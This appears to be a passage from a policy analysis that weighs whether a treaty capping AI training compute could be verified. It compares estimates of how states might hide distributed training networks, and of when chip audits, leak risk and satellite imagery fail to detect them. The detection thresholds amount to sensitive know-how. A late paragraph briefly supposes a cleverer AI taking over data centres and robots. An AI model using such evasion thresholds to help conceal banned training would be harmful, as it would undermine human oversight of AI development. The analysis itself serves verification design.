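A MIRI researcher reviewed the published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator from them. It estimates how efficiently many small groups of chips could train one model over the internet, and how good the resulting model would be. The published experiments are much smaller than a frontier run, so the simulator extends their trends to sizes nobody has tried. Cheating could be harder than MIRI estimates if those trends break down at scale, or easier if engineers find better methods.

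The results led MIRI to add a second limit. A group of chips now also needs registration if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The old rule counted only speed, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's H20, for example, counts as about 0.15 of an H100, so a group of about 100 H20s would not have needed registration under the old rule. Each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so a group of 14 now exceeds the limit.

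According to the simulation, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips, and the violator needs five times as many sites. The extra cost would probably not stop a state. At the price Scher and colleagues use, the chips for a network of 20,000 sites with 16 H100s each, the most that the rule allows, would cost about $10 billion. That is not much more than the White House requested for its spy agencies' chips in 2026.

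The number of sites matters more, because someone has to install and repair the machines at each one. If one technician could look after 20 sites, 4,000 sites would need 200 technicians and 20,000 sites would need 1,000. If each insider has a 0.1% chance of talking per year, as assumed earlier, that increase raises the chance of a leak within a year from 18% to 63%. As before, this assumes that the technicians understand what they are working on, and many might not.

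That many chips would also leave a gap in the makers' sales records. The 320,000 H100s in this example are about 0.7% of the world's roughly 44 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, so about 400 of the random serial-number checks described earlier would have a 95% chance of including at least one hidden chip.

MIRI relies on similar arguments. It expects the parties to locate nearly all existing chips when the treaty begins, at least one technician to report the network, and some inspections to reveal links from one site to the others. It concludes that lasting secrecy is "highly unlikely" but gives no probability. The simulation does not provide one either, because it models training and its cost but not technicians or inspectors.

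The conclusion also applies only to frontier-scale training. MIRI has a good case that nobody could secretly train a frontier model in this way, but a much weaker one that nobody could break its draft treaty, which bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. 80 H100s can complete a run of that size in a year. Five unregistered groups of 16 chips would be enough, or perhaps ten if slow links halved their efficiency. A network that small would involve a few people and leave no noticeable gap in the sales records.

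### Why the judgements differ

Koopmanschap and Barten sound much less confident than MIRI, though the two do not contradict each other directly.

| Source | What the violator hides | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Tens of thousands of small sites | Lasting secrecy is highly unlikely |
| AI Futures Project | One state project, with 500,000 H100-equivalents in the story | About a 10% chance of beating top experts undetected before 2040 |
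| Koopmanschap and Barten | A site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents | Nobody can rule it out |

All three could be true. Something can be unlikely and still impossible to rule out, and one building is easier to keep secret than 20,000. The AI Futures Project might agree that a site of 100,000 would stay hidden, but add that it would be too small to matter. But the authors also disagree about facts, starting with how many chips would be missing when the agreement starts.

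Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips, or 5% of their count, to remain unaccounted for, and they treat this number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The AI Futures Project's range ends at 1.4%. Much of the difference arises because Koopmanschap and Barten assume a search of mostly public records, while the AI Futures Project assumes that governments can inspect chipmakers' records. A first inventory under a real agreement would settle most of this disagreement. If random checks of serial numbers found that owners could not produce 3% of their chips, both MIRI and the AI Futures Project should become much less confident. If only 0.1% were missing, Koopmanschap and Barten would mainly have to worry about sites near the bottom of their range.

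Reductions in the computing needed to train a model are harder to deal with, because they make every hidden chip more useful each year. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the size below which a detection method stops working. For satellite images of unconcealed sites, it is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which can perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train at the start of a moratorium. The table shows how many years would pass before a site of each size could train an equally capable model within a year, if the computing needed fell at different rates.

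| Yearly fall in the computing needed | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite | 1.9 years | 4 years |
| Twofold | 3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.3-fold, if research restrictions worked well | 7.9 years | 16.7 years |

At the present rate, satellites would become unreliable for this purpose in about two years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so if models like those are the concern, satellites are already unreliable. Better chips would shorten all the times in the table, since more computing would fit into a building of the same size. Alexander expects that dangerous AI will one day need only the hardware of a university department, and that agreements between countries that don't trust each other will then be impossible.

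Restrictions on research could do more than better satellites to keep violations detectable, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future work how much such restrictions would slow the decline in detectability. *Suggestions For Further Work* raises a version of the same question, asking how much software progress would slow if developers could not run large experiments. One reader of the scenario thought that about 90% of progress depended on scale, in which case limits on computing would also hold back new methods. Other readers expect researchers working with small models to find a more efficient way of learning. If they are right, limits on large clusters would not prevent the discovery, and a secret project could use it on a few thousand chips. Developers could provide evidence now by recording how much computing they used to find and to confirm each successful method.

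All these estimates rely mostly on guesses about the quality of intelligence. MIRI thinks a violator could not hide every site from foreign agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten say agencies may be able to find smaller sites than outside researchers can, but do not know how much smaller. A government could test this without waiting for a violation by setting up a few undeclared clusters on its own territory and telling a trusted ally only that they exist. It could then count how many the ally's analysts find in a year and how many other buildings they mistake for clusters. The results would probably remain secret, but governments negotiating an agreement would learn from them how low a threshold they could enforce.

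The authors disagree about whether a small secret project would matter. Kokotajlo argues that the answer depends on how fast AI can improve itself. If a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies, with far more computing power, would get there in months if unrestrained. Anyone who fears the hidden cluster should therefore fear having no agreement even more. This is a persuasive case for a deal, but it does not help the verifier, who in that case would have two years to find the cluster.

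The argument that small projects fall behind also holds only if the lawful ones keep advancing. A member of the AI Futures Project's team acknowledged that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain one under a long shutdown. While everyone else waited, it could improve its methods ten- or a hundredfold over a decade and come within a few years of automating AI research. The critic who raised the ageing of chips thought a secret project would gain more under Plan A, because there would be many data centres and robots for a cleverer AI to take over, whereas after a shutdown a violator would have to build them in plain view.

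The team member and the critic could both be right, because they were describing different dangers. The team member meant a lead in AI research, and the critic meant what a state could do with that lead. For a moratorium that halts frontier training completely, the team member's point matters more, since it removes the main reason for the 10% estimate. The secret project would still take many years, but no lawful project would be ahead of it when it finished.
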